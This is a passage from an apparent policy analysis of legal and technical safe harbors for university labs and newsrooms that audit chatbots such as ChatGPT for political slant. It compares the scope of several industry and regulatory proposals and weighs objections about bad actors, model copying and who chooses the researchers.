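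### Would a political audit qualify?

Suppose a university lab wants to run a weekly script in the ChatGPT app to see whether the app's answers on abortion and immigration favour one side. The app's terms forbid the script, so the lab would benefit from a safe harbor. Whether a safe harbor would cover the lab depends on a few words in each text.

| Text | What it protects | Would the lab qualify? |
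|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal | Good-faith research into any system flaw | Probably |
| HackerOne's AI promise | Tests for a flaw or "unintended outcome" that mainly promote security or safety | Unclear |
| OpenAI's 2024 promise | Academic research on model safety | Unclear |
| Anthropic's bug bounty, if the lab tested Claude | Searches for security vulnerabilities | No |
| EU code of practice | Evaluation of systemic risks by outsiders with access under the code | Only if the company had accepted the lab and slant counted as such a risk |
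| Knight Institute's 2018 request | Work that informs the public about matters of public concern | Yes, if it had covered chatbots |

Protection under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* can depend on the word "unintended". A model that leans left by accident has produced an unintended outcome. If its developer had told it to favour one party, the outcome would be intended and testing for it might not be protected, even though the public would most want an auditor to find this kind of bias. The auditor could reply that it was testing for a potential unintended outcome and could not know the cause in advance.

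The lab would also have to show that its work mainly promotes the safety of the system or its users. A wrong polling date clearly harms a user, but one-sided advice on immigration is harder to call unsafe. In MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*, technology analyst Rob Enderle said that with AI "a vulnerability could be an unintended bias", but a company could adopt the promise and still disagree with him. HackerOne tells researchers to ask the company first when they are unsure, which for a political audit comes close to asking permission.

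The 2024 proposal is broader, but the lab would still have to argue that slant is a flaw, and people disagree about what a neutral answer is. Companies' own statements could help. OpenAI says ChatGPT should have no political bias, so it could hardly deny that such bias is a flaw.

A narrow safe harbor could even leave the lab worse off. If a company exempted safety research from its ban on scripts and said nothing about political research, its lawyers could argue that it had considered exceptions and left this one out.

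The disclosure rules can also delay findings until after an election. An auditor who reported a slant to the company on October 1, 2026 and then waited 90 days could not have published until December 30, eight weeks after the midterms. Even a wait of 30 business days would have ended on November 12, after the vote. A delay lets a company repair a security hole before criminals learn of it, but political slant gives criminals nothing comparable to exploit. A company that received the auditor's questions early could also correct the model's answers to those questions and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

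### Four threats

The lab might face an account ban, a lawsuit for breach of contract, a lawsuit over what it published, or action by the government.

| Threat | Legal safe harbor from the company | Technical safe harbor from the company | Safe harbor in a statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban | No help | Prevents or reverses it | Helps only if it restricts bans as well as lawsuits |
| Contract suit | Prevents it, or gives the lab a defence | No help | Gives the lab a defence, even if the company never agreed |
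| Defamation suit | Perhaps, if the company itself sues | No help | Helps if it covers publication |
| Subpoena or visa denial | No help | No help | Could limit both, if Congress chose to |

#### Account bans

Only the technical promise deals with bans directly. HackerOne's statement does not mention accounts. A researcher could argue that a company cannot exempt someone from its terms and then ban them for breaking those terms, but OpenAI and Anthropic both suspend accounts automatically when a filter detects a forbidden request, whether or not the user has an exemption. The lab would therefore need a named person at the company who could restore an account within a day or two.

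#### Contract suits

A legal safe harbor works best against contract suits, because the company is giving up its own right to sue. It would cover the lab's script. It would also cover a newsroom's fifty invented users if it waived the rule on registration details. Of these texts, only the Knight Institute's request explicitly covers research accounts.

The lab might still have to prove its good faith in court. If X had promised a safe harbor before it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group could have cited it in defending against the scraping claim. X would presumably have replied that the group had lost its protection by using somebody else's login, and the two sides would have argued about that instead. A safe harbor would save researchers more money if it also required a company that wrongly sued them to pay their legal fees, as California's anti-SLAPP law generally does.

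#### Defamation suits

The promises differ most on defamation. HackerOne's promise covers legal action "for Good Faith AI Research", which a company could read as protecting the testing but not the report that follows. Anthropic's promise also covers responsible disclosure, and the EU code expressly covers publication. The 2024 proposal rules out any legal action against a researcher who follows the rules, but the specific legal claims it lists all concern access.

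Someone who invents results to damage a company should be liable for it, which is a good reason not to protect everything a researcher publishes. A good-faith condition would exclude that person, but companies can also accuse honest researchers of inventing results. X accused Media Matters of manufacturing its findings, so under a safe harbor with that condition, the two sides would still have argued over much the same question.

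A company's promise also binds only that company. If the lab reported that a chatbot repeated a false story about a senator, the senator could still sue, and the company would at most confirm that the research was done in good faith.

#### Subpoenas and visas

No company can prevent a congressional committee from demanding the lab's emails. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses evaluators who work inside AI companies, recommends that both sides agree in advance how they will respond to demands for documents. Such an agreement would help the lab protect confidential material, but it would not let the lab refuse a demand.

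A statute could do more by protecting volunteers who donated their ChatGPT conversations. American law already lets researchers on some sensitive health topics refuse to hand over information that identifies their participants, even in response to a subpoena. A similar rule for AI audits probably wouldn't cover the researchers' own emails.

The lab's foreign members depend on the courts and the government for their visas. Judge Boasberg's order suspending the State Department's policy helps them more than any promise from OpenAI could.

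### Objections

#### Cover for bad actors

People who misuse a model could claim a safe harbor by calling themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that a court or reviewer would look at what the person did. Someone who posted online a model's false stories about polling stations would lose the protection, and all criminal laws would still apply.

The reply is convincing for lawsuits, which can wait until the facts are clear. It is less convincing for account suspensions, because companies have to stop misuse quickly and suspended users would flood an appeals process with claims to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues accept that it is hard to tell researchers from people misusing the model, but think outside reviewers make it manageable. The problem is much smaller for political audits, because a company could allow scripts that ask ordinary questions about parties and policies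 and keep every rule against jailbreaks.

#### Copying of models

A rival might call itself an auditor to copy a model. HackerOne says that duplicating a system to build a competing product may not count as good faith. Excluding such copying from protection would hardly restrict political auditors, as long as they could still train a small classifier to recognise refusals.

While it is under way, a large audit looks like an attempt to copy the model, so the company could also cap the number of prompts. The audit costed earlier needs 8,000 answers a week from each model, but to only 400 different questions, which is too few to be much use to a rival.

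#### Companies choosing their critics

If companies decide who counts as a researcher, they can favour friendly ones. They already choose the people they work with most closely. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI vets the members of its testing network and can choose which of them get projects, and that some members work as little as five to ten hours a year. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, NPR, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid questions about the field's independence.

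Longpre and colleagues would let third parties make the choice, beginning with partners of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government programme that gives researchers computing power. The University of Michigan already does this for data from the Meta 2020 studies. Longpre and colleagues admit that this would work badly if companies accepted only a few partners or excluded their critics.

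The government's role in the programme is a further problem for political audits. The National Science Foundation leads the programme, and in 2025 it cancelled grants for research on misinformation. An auditor might avoid OpenAI's favouritism but then depend on an agency that answers to the president. Protecting researchers based on their conduct avoids this problem because nobody has to choose them in advance.

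### Voluntary promises and statutes

A company can promise a safe harbor immediately. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that developers publish explicit permission for testing on their websites, open reporting channels for a wide range of harms, and promise not to retaliate. Companies can also write a safe harbor into a contract with a particular evaluator, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that negotiating one makes these agreements slower and more expensive. A small newsroom would do better with a public promise that it could rely on without a lawyer.

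A company can withdraw a voluntary promise of protection. HackerOne says companies should not remove protection retroactively, and Anthropic's policy keeps the old rules for flaws that people reported before a change. Such rules protect a finished study much better than a continuing one. A team that plans to question ChatGPT for ten years needs to know that next year's questions will have the same protection, and it could reasonably ask for a year's notice of any change.

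Voluntary promises also leave out the companies that auditors have most reason to fear, since a developer that sues its critics probably will not sign one. A statute would bind those companies too, and could protect researchers from prosecution, which a company cannot do.

But legislators would have to define good faith, and an agency would probably fill in the details. If that agency were the Federal Trade Commission, whose treatment of researchers has changed with the administration, auditors could lose their protection after an election. Putting the conditions in the statute and letting judges apply them would be safer. A statute that barred companies from closing auditors' accounts would meet more resistance than one that only barred lawsuits, since it would make a private business keep serving a customer it wanted to drop.

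The Knight Institute's phrase "matters of public concern" would cover a test of how a chatbot discusses abortion, even if no one had first shown that the answers were unsafe. A company could add this protection to its terms for ordinary questions only, letting researchers use scripts and publish without delay, without changing its rules on jailbreaks and copying.
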